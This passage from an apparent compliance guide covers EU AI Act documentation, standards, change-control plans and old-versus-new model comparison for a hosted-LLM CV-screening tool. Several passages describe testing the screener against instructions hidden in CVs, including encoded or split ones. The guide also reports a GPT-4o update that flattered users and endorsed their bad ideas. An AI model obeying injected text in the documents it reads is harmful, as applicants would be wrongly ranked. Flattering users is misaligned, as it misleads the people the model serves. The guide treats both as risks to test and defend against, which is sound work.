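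The technology policy scholar Ben Green makes a more fundamental objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He examined 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what such policies expect of them. He argues that the policies therefore do harm, because they let agencies adopt flawed algorithms on the grounds that a person will check them, and shift the blame for errors from those who built and chose the algorithm to the person overseeing it. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works.

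The AI Act holds the builder of a hiring tool to the same requirements whether or not a person reviews the output. Article 14 also requires oversight to be effective. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* interprets this as requiring more than the presence of a person, but acknowledges that it is hard to say how effective oversight must be.

Gaube and colleagues share much of Green's concern. They warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, in which people have the responsibility but not the power to prevent harm. They still consider oversight worth having as one safeguard among several, if an organisation designs it deliberately and judges it by how much it reduces harm. The Danish data and the LSAT experiment partly support this view, because people working with AI did better under some conditions.

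These replies are persuasive only if somebody measures the effect. The builder of a hiring tool assesses its own compliance, and Article 14 does not expressly require a test with real reviewers. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant. A firm that cites a stop button and a training certificate but doesn't know how many errors its users catch is doing what Green describes. If a test with planted errors shows that recruiters miss most wrong rejections, and a better screen doesn't help, the firm should stop the tool from rejecting anyone and use it only to suggest the order in which recruiters read the CVs.

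## Assembling the technical file and specifying permitted changes in advance

The firm behind the CV tool now has test reports, letters from its supplier, a check of the tool's explanations and a planted-error study. An authority that examines the tool will start from the technical file, so the file has to link every statement about the tool to its evidence, and the evidence to the version of the tool that produced it.

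### What goes into the file

Annex IV of the AI Act lists nine groups of information, to the extent that they apply to the system.

| Annex IV | What the CV firm puts in the file |
|---|---|
| 1. General description | Purpose, version, pictures of the recruiter's screen, instructions for use |
| 2. Components and development | Prompt, code structure, diploma table, use of the supplier's model, description of the test data, oversight design, security measures, test reports, predetermined changes |
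| 3. Capabilities, limits and control | Accuracy overall and by group, foreseeable failures such as unrecognised diplomas, the file types the tool can read |
| 4. Metrics | Why the firm reports recall and precision as well as accuracy |
| 5. Risk management | Risks, measures against them, and why the firm accepts what remains |
| 6. Changes | A dated list of changes over the tool's life |
| 7. Standards | Standards applied in full or in part, and the firm's own solution where it applied none |
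| 8. Declaration | A copy of the EU declaration of conformity |
| 9. Monitoring | The plan for checking the tool after release |

Test reports need a date and the signature of the person responsible, so a live dashboard that overwrites last month's figures is not enough.

The annex prescribes the file's contents but not how to organize them into an argument. An index of claims can do this, with a row for each claim in the instructions for use. For the claim that the tool matched a recruiter panel on 87% of 1,000 applications, the row would point to the document that set the 84% minimum, the signed report, the 1,000 decisions, and the exact prompt and model version. A reviewer can test the index by picking five claims and asking for the evidence; if the firm needs days to find it, the index does not work.

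CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286*, the October 2025 draft of a European standard on quality management, recommends linking each version of a system to the specific models, software and datasets it contains. Under this approach, changing the CV tool's prompt or diploma table creates a new version, even if recruiters notice no difference.

### Documenting a model the firm cannot inspect

Annex IV requires the technical file to describe how the provider used, integrated or modified pre-trained systems from third parties. The legislators evidently expected providers to use components they had not made, so missing details about the weights do not by themselves make a file incomplete. The file must still show that the whole application complies. The provider can treat the model as an engineer treats a bought-in part, by specifying what it has to do, testing whether it does so, and recording what remains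 unknown.

The record should separate what the supplier stated from what the firm measured. An entry might read:

> The tool uses a hosted language model, pinned to the version of 3 March 2027, with randomness set to zero. The supplier states that it trained the model on web pages and licensed text. We do not know which languages the training data covered. We asked on 4 April, and the supplier declined to tell us on 15 April. We therefore tested the tool on 1,100 applications each in German, French and Portuguese (report 14) and sell it only for those languages. We have not tested CVs that mix languages, so the tool sends them to a recruiter without a score.

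The draft standard also requires written criteria for choosing suppliers, and evidence that bought-in components stay under the control of the provider's quality management system. The firm can't control the model's weights, but it decides which model versions enter its product. It can reasonably meet this requirement by admitting only versions that pass its own tests, logging which version produced each score, and keeping a way to stop scoring.

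### Who assesses the system and who signs

Most providers of Annex III systems assess their own systems. Providers of biometric systems, such as face identification, may do so only if they have applied harmonised standards or common specifications (the Commission's own technical rules) that cover the requirements. Otherwise a notified body must assess the system. If no such standards or specifications exist, a biometrics firm therefore needs an outside assessment, while the CV firm is only less certain that its own assessment will withstand scrutiny. For AI in a regulated product, a single technical file covers both the Act and the product law.

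Every provider also needs a quality management system. Article 17 lists its thirteen elements, from a compliance strategy to named responsibilities, and lets firms scale them to their size. In a firm of twelve people, one person can hold several roles, but whoever writes the prompt should not approve its test results. The draft standard also describes consulting workers and their representatives as essential when a provider develops a recruitment system, a step that a small software firm could easily overlook.

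The declaration of conformity must list the standards the provider applied. Because the CV tool processes personal data, the declaration must also state that the tool complies with EU data protection law. The director should therefore read the data protection assessment as well as the test reports before signing it.

Small and medium-sized firms may present the Annex IV information on a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept. The form shortens the description, but the same testing is still required. Article 63 originally offered a simplified quality management system only to microenterprises, which have fewer than ten staff. In 2025 the Commission proposed extending this to all small and medium-sized firms, so a firm with twelve staff should check the amended wording before relying on the simplified system.

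### Which standards are ready

If a system complies with a harmonised standard whose reference is published in the Official Journal, authorities must presume that it meets the requirements the standard covers. The European Commission explains that it is then up to the authorities to disprove compliance. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards in ten areas, but by early December 2026 only the reference for the quality management standard had been published in the Journal.

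CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced EN 18286 in July as the first standard in support of the Act. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, the standard took effect for this purpose on 14 October, after the Commission published Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274.

EN 18286 gives the CV firm less protection than its title suggests. The October 2025 draft, which may differ from the published version, lists the provisions it covers. These include nearly all of Article 17, monitoring after release, and the duty to draw up a technical file and keep it current. The list omits the file's required contents and the rule that lets small firms scale down their quality management. A firm that follows the standard can presume that its procedures are adequate, but it cannot presume that 87% accuracy is adequate.

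The other standards are still drafts. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a July data sheet from Luxembourg, lists most of them. Several are at the enquiry stage, in which national standards bodies comment on the text. These include CEN's *prEN 18229-1* on logging, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* on cybersecurity and CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026).

| Subject | Document | Latest stage found |
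|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | In the Official Journal since October 2026 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Enquiry, May 2026 |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Enquiry since 28 May 2026; publication planned for 30 May 2027 |
| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | In development; German edition of the draft due January 2027 |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | In development, July 2026 |
| Accuracy in general | prEN 18229-4 | In development |
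| Accuracy of language systems | prEN ISO/IEC 23282 | Draft issued September 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Enquiry since 7 May 2026; publication planned for January 2027 |
| Bias, datasets, conformity assessment | prEN 18283, 18284, 18285 | In development, July 2026 |

Two draft standards matter most for the accuracy of the CV tool. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes prEN 18229-4, which covers accuracy for all AI systems. In September, the German standards body DIN (2026) issued a draft on evaluation methods for language-processing systems, which is closer to what the firm does.

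Robustness is harder to trace because the committee has renumbered its drafts. Part 2 of the 18229 series used to cover accuracy and robustness. The catalogue entry in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* still has that title, but its abstract now describes transparency. The Commission requested accuracy and robustness as separate subjects, so robustness may get its own part, but the Luxembourg list does not mention one. Builders should check a draft's abstract as well as its title before buying it.

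EN 18286 took about a year to go from enquiry draft to the Official Journal. At that pace, the May 2026 drafts would arrive around May 2027, although the logging standard is already planned for late summer. The transparency standard might not arrive until about the end of 2027, when the duties for hiring tools begin. The process is also hard for a small firm to follow. On 27 November, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness about how the standards are made.

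### What to rely on in the meantime

Harmonised standards are voluntary. CEN's draft *EN 18286* (2026) lets a provider demonstrate compliance through any combination of harmonised standards, common specifications, other standards and its own technical solutions. The firm can therefore use the methods in a draft, but it must justify them itself. It should record the draft's number and date and describe the draft as a technical solution, because the drafts carry a warning that they must not be called European Standards.

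Certification to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, only partly substitutes for the quality management that the Act requires. It can help a firm set up its procedures, but the European Commission considers the standard's goals and definitions out of line with the Act's requirements.

The finished standards will also leave hard decisions to the builder. The risk management draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but sets no acceptable level itself. The cybersecurity draft has a clause of about one page on threats to generative models, including language models. It also allows alternative measures where a technique is not reasonably attainable, if the provider justifies them in the technical file. This helps a firm that cannot retrain a hosted model to resist hidden instructions and has to filter them out of CVs instead.

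### Which changes the firm can assess in advance

The supplier will eventually replace the model, so the firm needs to know whether it can assess the replacement in advance. Under Article 3(23), a change counts as a substantial modification only if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment. For systems that "continue to learn" after release, Article 43(4) adds that changes to the system and its performance are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical file.

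Recital 128 describes continued learning as automatic adaptation of how a system carries out its functions. A hosted language model with fixed weights does not adapt in this way. Its supplier trains a new model and withdraws the old one, so the special rule in Article 43(4) for systems that continue to learn probably does not cover the replacement.

The firm can still argue from the definition in Article 3(23), which is not limited to learning systems. Under that definition, a replacement planned in the initial assessment is not a substantial modification, whatever caused it. An authority could object that this reading makes Article 43(4) superfluous, since every planned change would already be exempt. The firm's reading seems better, because the legislators had a reason to mention learning systems separately. Such systems change without anyone deciding on each change, so without Article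 43(4) it would be doubtful whether the provider had "planned" those changes.

The October 2025 draft of EN 18286 gives the firm some support, because its clause on predetermined changes covers continuous learning "and other situations". But the clause is optional and does not appear in the draft's table of covered provisions, so following it creates no presumption of compliance.

Even on the favourable reading, the firm has to foresee a definite change. A firm that tests two models in the initial assessment has plainly foreseen a switch from one to the other, but a firm that writes only that it may adopt "any improved model" has foreseen a change without knowing what it will be. A plan for models that do not yet exist is therefore more open to challenge, although strict pass limits make it easier to defend.

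### The FDA's change control plans

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has a more developed system. Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in December 2022, allows the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan together with a device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new submission, as long as the device remains safe and effective. The FDA may require the plan to include performance requirements and a duty to notify users if the device does not work as intended.

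The FDA's final guidance of December 2024 on AI-enabled devices recommends three parts:

- a description of the planned modifications, specific enough for the manufacturer to verify and validate each one
- a modification protocol, which covers data management, retraining, performance tests with acceptance criteria, and the procedure for releasing updates
- an impact assessment, which weighs the benefits and risks of each modification and of all of them together

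CEN-CENELEC's draft suggests almost the same contents, so a builder of medical software can use one structure for both markets. The legal effect differs because the FDA reviews a plan before the manufacturer may rely on it, while nobody outside the CV firm has to read its plan before release. The CV firm therefore has more freedom than an American manufacturer in writing its plan, but less certainty that an authority will later accept it.

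The American guidance fits hosted language models poorly because it is written for manufacturers that can describe how they will retrain their models and on which data. A builder that rents a model knows neither. In October 2023 the FDA stated that it had not yet authorised any device powered by a large language model, and in November 2024 its advisers met to discuss devices based on generative AI. A plan for such a device would have to rely mainly on tests of the finished product. The manufacturer would also have to persuade the FDA that "the supplier's next version" is a specific enough description of a planned change.

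### A change plan for the CV tool

The firm might define the permitted change as replacing Model A, the version in use, with Model B, a newer version from the same supplier that passed the same tests in the initial assessment.

| Subject | Permitted | Outside the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Switching between A and B; moving to a later version from the same supplier that passes every test | Another supplier, fine-tuning, a model that can search the web or use other tools |
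| Prompt | Rewording to suit a new model | Adding, dropping or reweighting criteria |
| Diploma table | Adding or correcting entries | Removing a country |
| Use | None | New languages, types of job or purposes |

A change outside the plan needs a separate decision on whether it requires a new assessment. A new model must pass all these tests:

| Test | Pass limit |
|---|---|
| Agreement with the recruiter panel, all applicants | Lower end of the 95% interval at least 84% |
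| Agreement for women, men, applicants over 50 and each language | Measured result at least 84%, from at least 1,100 applications per group |
| Suitable applicants found | At least 70% |
| Name or date of birth changed | Shortlisting rates differ by no more than 1 percentage point |
| Five rewrites of each CV | Same decision for at least 90% of CVs |
| 100 CVs with hidden instructions | No rejected CV reaches the shortlist |
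| 200 stated reasons for rejection | At most 15 have no measurable effect |
| 32 planted wrong rejections | Recruiters catch at least 20 |

The rest of the plan could read:

> The head of testing, who does not write prompts, runs the tests on job applications that the prompt's author has not seen, then signs and dates the reports. The managing director approves the release in writing. Employers receive the new figures and instructions 14 days before the switch. We keep the old version ready for 30 days and return to it within one working day if recruiters overrule more than six of 30 sampled rejections in any three vacancies. We begin testing at least 90 days before the supplier retires the version in use. If no model has passed by the retirement date, the tool stops scoring and shows recruiters all applications in order of arrival.

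The last two sentences are necessary because the firm can return to an old version only while the supplier still offers it.

The limits stay fixed from one change to the next. If the firm compared each new model only with its predecessor and tolerated a loss of one percentage point, accuracy could fall from 87% to 83% in four changes without any single change failing. Both the FDA and CEN-CENELEC want a plan to consider this kind of cumulative effect.

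The groups have to be large because small ones make the pass limit unreliable. Suppose that one model truly agrees with the panel on 87% of applications in a group and another on only 82%. If errors are independent, their chances of scoring at least 84% in the test are roughly:

| Applications in the group | The 87% model passes | The 82% model passes |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 91% | 26% |
| 1,100 | 99.9% | 5% |

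With 200 applications, the firm would accept about one in four of the models that are clearly worse for that group. It would also reject about one in eleven of the models that are as good as the current one, and might then have to stop scoring for no good reason.

### Choosing between a broad and a narrow plan

A broad plan takes more work at the start. For three languages, the firm needs 3,300 judged applications and has 1,000. If three recruiters each spend two minutes on each of the other 2,300, they will need 230 hours in total. A narrow plan that allows only a switch between A and B could use a smaller set, but it wouldn't cover any later model.

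A broad plan saves only a modest amount of time for the CV tool, because the firm has to test a new model anyway and is its own assessor. A reassessment adds a fresh examination of the file and the quality management system, a new declaration and an updated registration. If that takes 40 hours, the plan has to cover about six model changes to recover the 230 hours. The larger test set is still worth having, because without it the firm cannot tell whether the tool works equally well for each group.

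Reassessment of a medical device can mean waiting months for a notified body while the date when the supplier will retire the model approaches. A broad plan of permitted changes can save enough time on the first change to justify the work of writing it, provided that the notified body accepts the plan in advance.

The CV firm should test at least two models before release, so that it has one replacement whose status as a permitted change is hardly in doubt. It should apply the plan's limits to later models too, but whenever it adopts a model that did not exist at the first self-assessment, it should complete a new full self-assessment and sign a new declaration. This takes about a week and means the firm doesn't have to depend on a disputed reading of Article 3(23).

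## Comparing the old and new model when the supplier changes it

A new model can meet every overall limit in the CV firm's change plan and still reverse the decision on one applicant in eight. The firm can find those applicants only by running the old and new versions on the same applications while the supplier still offers both.

### How a hosted model changes

Some model names always point to a recent release. Google switched "gemini-flash-latest" to a preview of Gemini 3 Flash in January 2026 and to Gemini 3.5 Flash in May. A developer's forum post, *Prepaid credits depleted ~10x faster than expected*, reports another switch, to Gemini 3.6 Flash, around 21 July. The developer was using the model to classify short texts and expected about 50 tokens per answer. The new release reasoned before answering by default and cost roughly five times as much per token, so the developer noticed the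 change on the bill. The developer might have taken much longer to notice a change that affected only the answers.

A version number in the name does not guarantee a fixed version either. On 8 October 2026, Google deprecated Gemini 3.7 Flash, which it had released eight weeks earlier, and began sending requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash. It replaced 3.5 with 3.6 in the same way. The change log announced the deprecation and the rerouting in one entry. Requests keep working, so a builder that doesn't read the log could be selling decisions from a model it has never tested. The rerouting applied to the Gemini API. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* still listed both older models as supported on 16 November, so a builder has to know which Google service it uses as well as which model.

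The supplier can also change the settings around a model. In its migration guide, Google Cloud tells customers to check whether the default content filters have changed. A stricter filter might block the CV of a nurse who worked in a sexual health clinic, and a tool that turns a missing answer into a score of 0 would then reject her. Google also warns that Gemini 3 Pro and later models do not use OCR (software that reads text from images) by default on scanned PDFs. The CV tool extracts text with its own code, but if a builder sends PDFs straight to the model, scanned CVs could suddenly score badly.

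Suppliers are also removing the temperature setting, which controls randomness. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the API version of 21 October 2026 rejects requests that set it, and Google Cloud tells customers to remove it. The CV firm's technical file states that randomness is set to zero. If the new model does not accept the setting, the firm would have to delete that statement and measure how much the model's outputs vary across repeated runs.

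Finally, a model with unchanged weights can produce worse output because of the hardware and software that run it. In September 2025, Anthropic described three faults that had overlapped in August and early September. One sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for much longer inputs, affecting 0.8% of that model's requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Anthropic's evaluations had missed the faults, and pinning a model version did not protect builders from them.

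The firm can look for such faults by scoring the same 50 CVs every day. If a fault affects 16% of requests, it will almost certainly affect at least one of the 50. If it affects 0.8%, the chance is 1 − 0.992^50, or about 33% per day, and the affected score may still look normal, so the daily run may miss the fault for days.

### How much notice suppliers give

Suppliers have different policies for retiring models. OpenAI's minimum notice depends on the type of model. Microsoft, which sells access to models from OpenAI and others through its Foundry service, sets a retirement date when a model launches. Google Cloud announces a retirement date once the next stable version is out.

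| Supplier | Minimum notice | Other terms | Recent case |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months for generally available models, 3 for specialised variants, sometimes 2 weeks for previews | Faster if safety or compliance requires it | GPT-4.1: 3 months, ending 14 January 2027 |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Publishes an earliest retirement date, usually a year after release | Claude Opus 4.5: 60 days, ending 22 January 2027 |
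| Microsoft | 60 days, or 30 for previews | Usually retires models 18 months after launch, with no extensions | Two GPT-4o versions: upgraded to GPT-5.1 on 31 March 2026 |
| Google, Gemini API | No fixed period in the change log | May reroute requests to a newer model | Gemini 3 Pro Preview: 11 days |
| Google Cloud | No fixed period in its definitions | Blocks new users a month before retirement | Gemini 2.0 Flash: retired 1 June 2026 |

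These policies are weaker than a contract. OpenAI announced the end of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 only three months ahead, despite its six-month minimum, and gave no reason for the shorter notice. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy, *Model Deprecations*, generally promised six months' notice, but the current one promises 60 days. A builder that needs longer notice has to get it written into the contract.

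Sixty days' notice leaves the CV firm only 16 days for testing, prompt changes and approval, because its plan gives employers 14 days' notice before a switch and keeps the old version ready for 30 days afterward. Six months would leave about 138 days, and the three months for GPT-4.1 leave 48. The firm should therefore count back from the earliest possible retirement date rather than wait for the supplier's email. If it rents a Claude model through Amazon Bedrock, it also has to check Amazon's dates, because Amazon sets the retirement schedule there.

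Microsoft lets customers of its standard service choose what happens when a model version is retired. A deployment can move to a new version when Microsoft changes the default, move only when the old version expires, or stop working when the old version expires. The CV firm should choose the last option, since it plans to stop scoring if no tested model is available, and the other two could move it to a model it has not tested. Before the GPT-4o upgrade, for example, Microsoft had not offered GPT-5.1 on its standard regional service, so customers there could have tested it only through another type of deployment.

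The firm should also keep its test cases and prompts on its own systems. OpenAI scheduled its evaluation tool and its service for storing reusable prompts to shut down on 30 November 2026.

### Running the model yourself

A builder that runs a downloaded open-weight model on its own servers decides when to replace it, and can keep the same weights for ten years. It can also rerun a two-year-old decision when an applicant complains, which a builder cannot do if its supplier has retired the hosted model it used.

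A builder that runs downloaded weights has to secure the servers, install patches, provide enough capacity and watch for new attacks. The supplier of a hosted model may block a newly discovered kind of hidden instruction without announcing it, but with downloaded weights the builder has to do this itself. In a firm of twelve people, the work could take up a large part of one person's time.

Even if the builder keeps the same weights, new serving software, different hardware or compression of the weights can change scores, so the builder should run the same comparison after such changes. As a compromise, the builder can use an open-weight model hosted by a cloud company. If that company withdraws the model, the builder can move the same weights to another host, but it still has to check that the scores stay the same.

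### Why a better average is not enough

A model update can make previously correct answers wrong. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) tested this on a task similar to CV screening, in which models graded a passage's relevance to a search query from 0 to 3. The study compared these grades with human ones across successive releases of Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama, keeping the prompts fixed and changing only the model version.

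Newer versions were not consistently better. In one update of Gemini Flash-Lite, agreement with the human grades rose, but the new version got 5.7% of the previously correct cases wrong. The study also covers the pairs of models in Google's October rerouting. With a simple prompt, their agreement changed by less than two percentage points. With a more elaborate prompt that had the model score each passage against a list of questions, moving from Gemini 3.5 Flash to 3.6 lowered agreement by 2.4 points on one dataset and raised it by 5.7 on the other.

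These rates show that a builder cannot treat a newer release from the same family as a safe replacement. They come from web search and a four-point scale, so a builder cannot use them to predict how many CV decisions an update will reverse.

Nobody has a reliable way to predict which applicants an update will affect. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) tested possible predictors of negative flips, which are cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. These included the new model's confidence and how far its output probabilities had moved. No measure worked best for every task or every update, and combining several rarely helped. Many also require access to a model's internals, which closed APIs do not provide. The firm therefore has to run the cases through both versions and count the negative flips.

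A comparison can also mislead if all the test questions have the same correct answer. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same questions. The first version of the paper reported that GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that every number in the test was prime. The March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime", so the test showed a change in the model's usual answer and hardly measured its mathematical ability. Chen, Zaharia and Zou later added composite numbers and found a smaller fall, from 84% to 51%.

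They also reported that far less of GPT-4's code ran without editing. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that the June version had put formatting marks around its code, which the test counted as failure. They agreed that the model's behaviour had changed but disputed that it had become less capable. A builder's reference set needs both suitable and unsuitable applicants, because otherwise a model that shortlists everybody could look excellent. A harmless change of format can also stop the tool's code from reading the score, so the firm should count unreadable answers separately from wrong ones.

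### The comparison, step by step

1. Run both versions in the same week, with the same prompt, diploma table, threshold and code. Old results may no longer describe the old version.
2. Check the form of the replies. Count missing scores, refusals and blocked CVs, and find out how the tool handled each.
3. Run the old version twice. Any decisions that differ between these two runs show how much changes by chance.
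4. Compare the two versions applicant by applicant. Count how many decisions go from right to wrong and how many from wrong to right, for everyone and for each group.
5. Read the CVs whose decisions changed for the worse, looking for something they have in common.
6. Repeat the tests of rewording, altered names, hidden instructions, stated reasons and human oversight.
7. Run the new version beside the old one on current vacancies, then switch, with the old version ready to return.

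In the firm's first test, the tool was right about 166 of the 200 applicants over 50. Suppose the firm reruns the same pinned version and again gets 870 correct decisions in total, but this time the tool is right about 170 of the 200. At least eight decisions have changed although the firm changed nothing. If the firm compared the new model with the stored 166 rather than the rerun's 170, it would underestimate any decline among older applicants.

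In step 6, the firm has to draw new material for two of the tests. It should check the stated reasons for 200 applicants whom the new version rejects. For the oversight test, it should plant errors made by the new version, since recruiters may have learned to spot the old version's errors. More fluent reasons could also make errors harder to notice, even if the new version makes fewer errors.

### Counting the changed decisions

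Suppose the new version matches the panel on 880 applications, ten more than the old one. The paired results are as follows:

| | All 1,000 | Over 50 | 50 or younger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both versions right | 810 | 150 | 660 |
| Right before, wrong now | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| Wrong before, right now | 70 | 5 | 65 |
| Both versions wrong | 60 | 25 | 35 |
| Old accuracy | 87% | 85% | 87.5% |
| New accuracy | 88% | 77.5% | 90.6% |

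The total number of errors barely changes, but 130 decisions are different. Half of the new version's 120 errors are ones the old version did not make, so testing recruiters with the old planted errors would cover only part of the problem.

McNemar's test, which the firm already uses for altered names, can also compare the old and new versions. It uses only the applicants for whom one version was right and the other was wrong. If the versions were equally accurate, each would be equally likely to be the right one for any such applicant.

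For all applicants, the statistic is (60 − 70)² / (60 + 70) = 0.8, below the usual threshold of 3.84, so the firm cannot claim that the new version is more accurate. For applicants over 50, it is (20 − 5)² / 25 = 9.0, which is above the threshold. A fair coin tossed 25 times would land on the same side at least 20 times in about 0.4% of attempts, so chance is a poor explanation for this decline.

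If the firm tests women, men, people over 50 and three languages, correcting for multiple tests raises the threshold to about 7.0, and the result of 9.0 still exceeds it. The correction reduces false alarms, but missing a real decline may be worse than investigating a false alarm. If the result is 5, someone should therefore read the CVs, even if the firm would not report the decline as proven.

If the firm treated 85% and 77.5% as results from two separate samples of 200 people, the fall of 7.5 points would have a margin of 7.6 points, and the firm might dismiss it. The paired calculation reduces the margin to 4.8 points because it takes into account that both versions judged the same people. The evidence is much weaker if most of the 20 worsened cases come from one vacancy.

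The result for everyone else is 6.0, in the new version's favour. So the new version is probably better for applicants of 50 or younger and worse for older ones, and the two effects nearly cancel out in the total. The gap between the groups has grown from 2.5 points to 13.

The change plan requires at least 84% accuracy for people over 50, measured on at least 1,100 applications. The new model scored 77.5% on the first 200. The firm could run the other 900, but a model with a true accuracy of 84% would score that low on 200 applications only about 1% of the time, so it makes more sense to find the cause first. A small sample can be enough to reject a model early, but the firm still needs at least 1,100 applications to approve one.

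Yu and colleagues identified several causes of worsened judgements, including stricter readings of the criteria, too much weight on one aspect and superficial keyword matching. Any of these could hurt older applicants. For example, if the new version looks for the names of current payroll programs, it may overlook someone with twenty years' experience of older ones. The firm can test this by adding the current names to those of the 20 CVs whose applicants have equivalent skills, then scoring them again.

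The builder should not solve the problem by keeping the old version for applicants over 50. The tool would have to sort people by age before assessing them, and the arrangement would end when the supplier retired the old version. Sheng and Lu propose sending risky cases back to an old model, and a builder could do that temporarily for cases such as unusual file layouts.

### Prompts written for the old model

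The firm wrote its prompt by trying different wordings on the old model and keeping what worked, so comparing the two models with that prompt favours the old one. When Yu and colleagues replaced GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini, exact agreement on one dataset fell from 56% to 36% with a simple prompt but rose from 39% to 45% with a question-based one. A firm that tested only one of these prompts would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

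Google Cloud recommends refining prompts repeatedly until the new version performs as well as the old. As with the first prompt, the firm has to do this on applications outside its test set. Otherwise the comparison will have the opposite bias, and the new version will look better than it is.

A fair comparison has three parts:

| Run | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Old model, current prompt | What employers have now |
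| New model, current prompt | What would happen after an unannounced switch |
| New model, revised prompt | What employers would get after a planned switch |

The firm should use the last row to decide whether to release the new version. The middle row shows how much harm a forced upgrade could do. The firm should set the number of prompt revisions in advance and run the final prompt once on the locked test set. If it revises the prompt again because of the result, it needs fresh applications for the next test. The plan allows the firm to reword the prompt but not to add criteria, so awarding extra points for long experience to correct the decline among older applicants would require a separate decision.

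The threshold can cause similar confusion. If the new version scores everyone three points higher, a threshold of 70 will let more people through, even though the ranking of applicants is unchanged. The firm should plot both sets of scores before it studies the decisions. The change plan does not mention the threshold, so the firm would have to decide separately whether changing it is allowed.

Test cases can also favour the new model. Firms often, and sensibly, add each complaint to their tests, but the old version got those cases wrong, so a new version cannot do worse on them. If a firm adds 50 such cases and the new version gets 30 right, the new version leads 30 to 0 on them, even if it makes just as many mistakes as the old one elsewhere. Complaints belong in a set that the firm uses to check repairs, separate from the sample it uses to calculate accuracy.

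### What the old tests miss

Rerunning tests on the new model can find only faults that somebody has written a test for. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update of GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. It began to withdraw the update three days later. By OpenAI's account, the standard evaluations and a trial with a small group of users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery and released the update anyway.

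The CV firm could make the same mistake with its tests of hidden instructions. If the old model could not decode scrambled instructions, the firm had no reason to test them. A more capable model may decode and follow them. The results of the 100 existing attacks would then stay the same, even though a new kind of attack had become possible. The firm should add tests with instructions in other languages, in simple codes and split across several sections of a CV.

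A new model may also be better at guessing what a CV leaves out. If it can infer an applicant's age from the style of an old diploma, changing only the date of birth will no longer reveal bias against older people. Comparing pairs of CVs that differ in several age-related details, such as graduation years, old job titles and software names, is a better test, provided that the qualifications stay equivalent.

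Other abilities matter only if the builder uses them. Google Cloud announced in November that the Gemini 4 models accept Word files directly. If the firm dropped its own text extraction, it would have to test whether the model also reads comments, tracked changes or hidden text. Until it has tested such a feature, the firm should leave it off. This gives up some of the new version's abilities, but it means the old tests cover more of what the model does.

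The firm also needs people to examine the new model without a checklist. Two recruiters could spend a day trying it on CVs they choose themselves and write down anything that seems odd. This will not give the firm a percentage, but it can turn each observation into a test. It should agree beforehand that one serious, repeatable fault is enough to delay the release.

### The trial and the way back

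The firm can next have both versions score current applications while recruiters see only the old version's results. Google Cloud calls this shadow mode. It reveals problems with inputs that past applications don't contain, such as a new CV template or a job title that did not exist two years ago. The employer has to agree, because each CV goes to a second model, and data protection law applies to that transfer too.

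To compare the versions, recruiters need to judge only the CVs on which the results differ, without seeing which version gave which result. If the versions score 2,000 applications and disagree on 13%, as in the test, that leaves 260 CVs, which would take about nine hours at two minutes each. Both versions will get some of the other 1,740 wrong, but these shared errors would not change the comparison.

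Google Cloud also suggests showing the new version to some users and comparing their reactions. A hiring tool should use the same version for every applicant to a given vacancy. If each version scored half the applicants for one job, two equally good people could get different results because different versions scored them. Recruiters' approval provides little evidence about wrongly rejected applicants, so the change plan uses samples of rejected CVs to decide when to return to the old version.

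To go back, the firm needs the exact old combination of model, prompt, threshold and code. It should rehearse going back before the switch, by restoring the old version on a test system and checking that the 50 daily CVs get their usual scores. If the service redirects old model names to newer models, this may be the only way to discover that the old version no longer exists.

A reviewer can check the comparison by asking for the list of all 130 changed decisions, with both versions' scores and the run dates. She can recalculate the counts for each group in a few minutes, then open some of the 60 worsened cases and ask what the firm did about them.

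Returning to the old version does not correct the scores that the new version has already given. If the new version ran for two weeks on three vacancies with 200 applicants each, the firm has to score all 600 people again with the old version and give the employers the names of those whose result changes. The firm can do this only if its logs record which version scored each applicant, and rescoring helps the applicants only if the employers have not yet filled the jobs.

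## Deciding whether a model change requires a new conformity assessment

After comparing the old and new models, the firm has to decide whether the switch is a substantial modification. If it is, the modified tool counts as a new system under the Act and needs its own conformity assessment. An authority that later examines the tool may disagree with the firm's decision.

Article 96(1)(c), reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 96*, requires the Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification, and *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists them as planned. As far as public reports show, the Commission had not published even a draft by early December 2026, so the firm has to rely on the wording of the Act and on similar tests in other EU product law.

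### The definition, clause by clause

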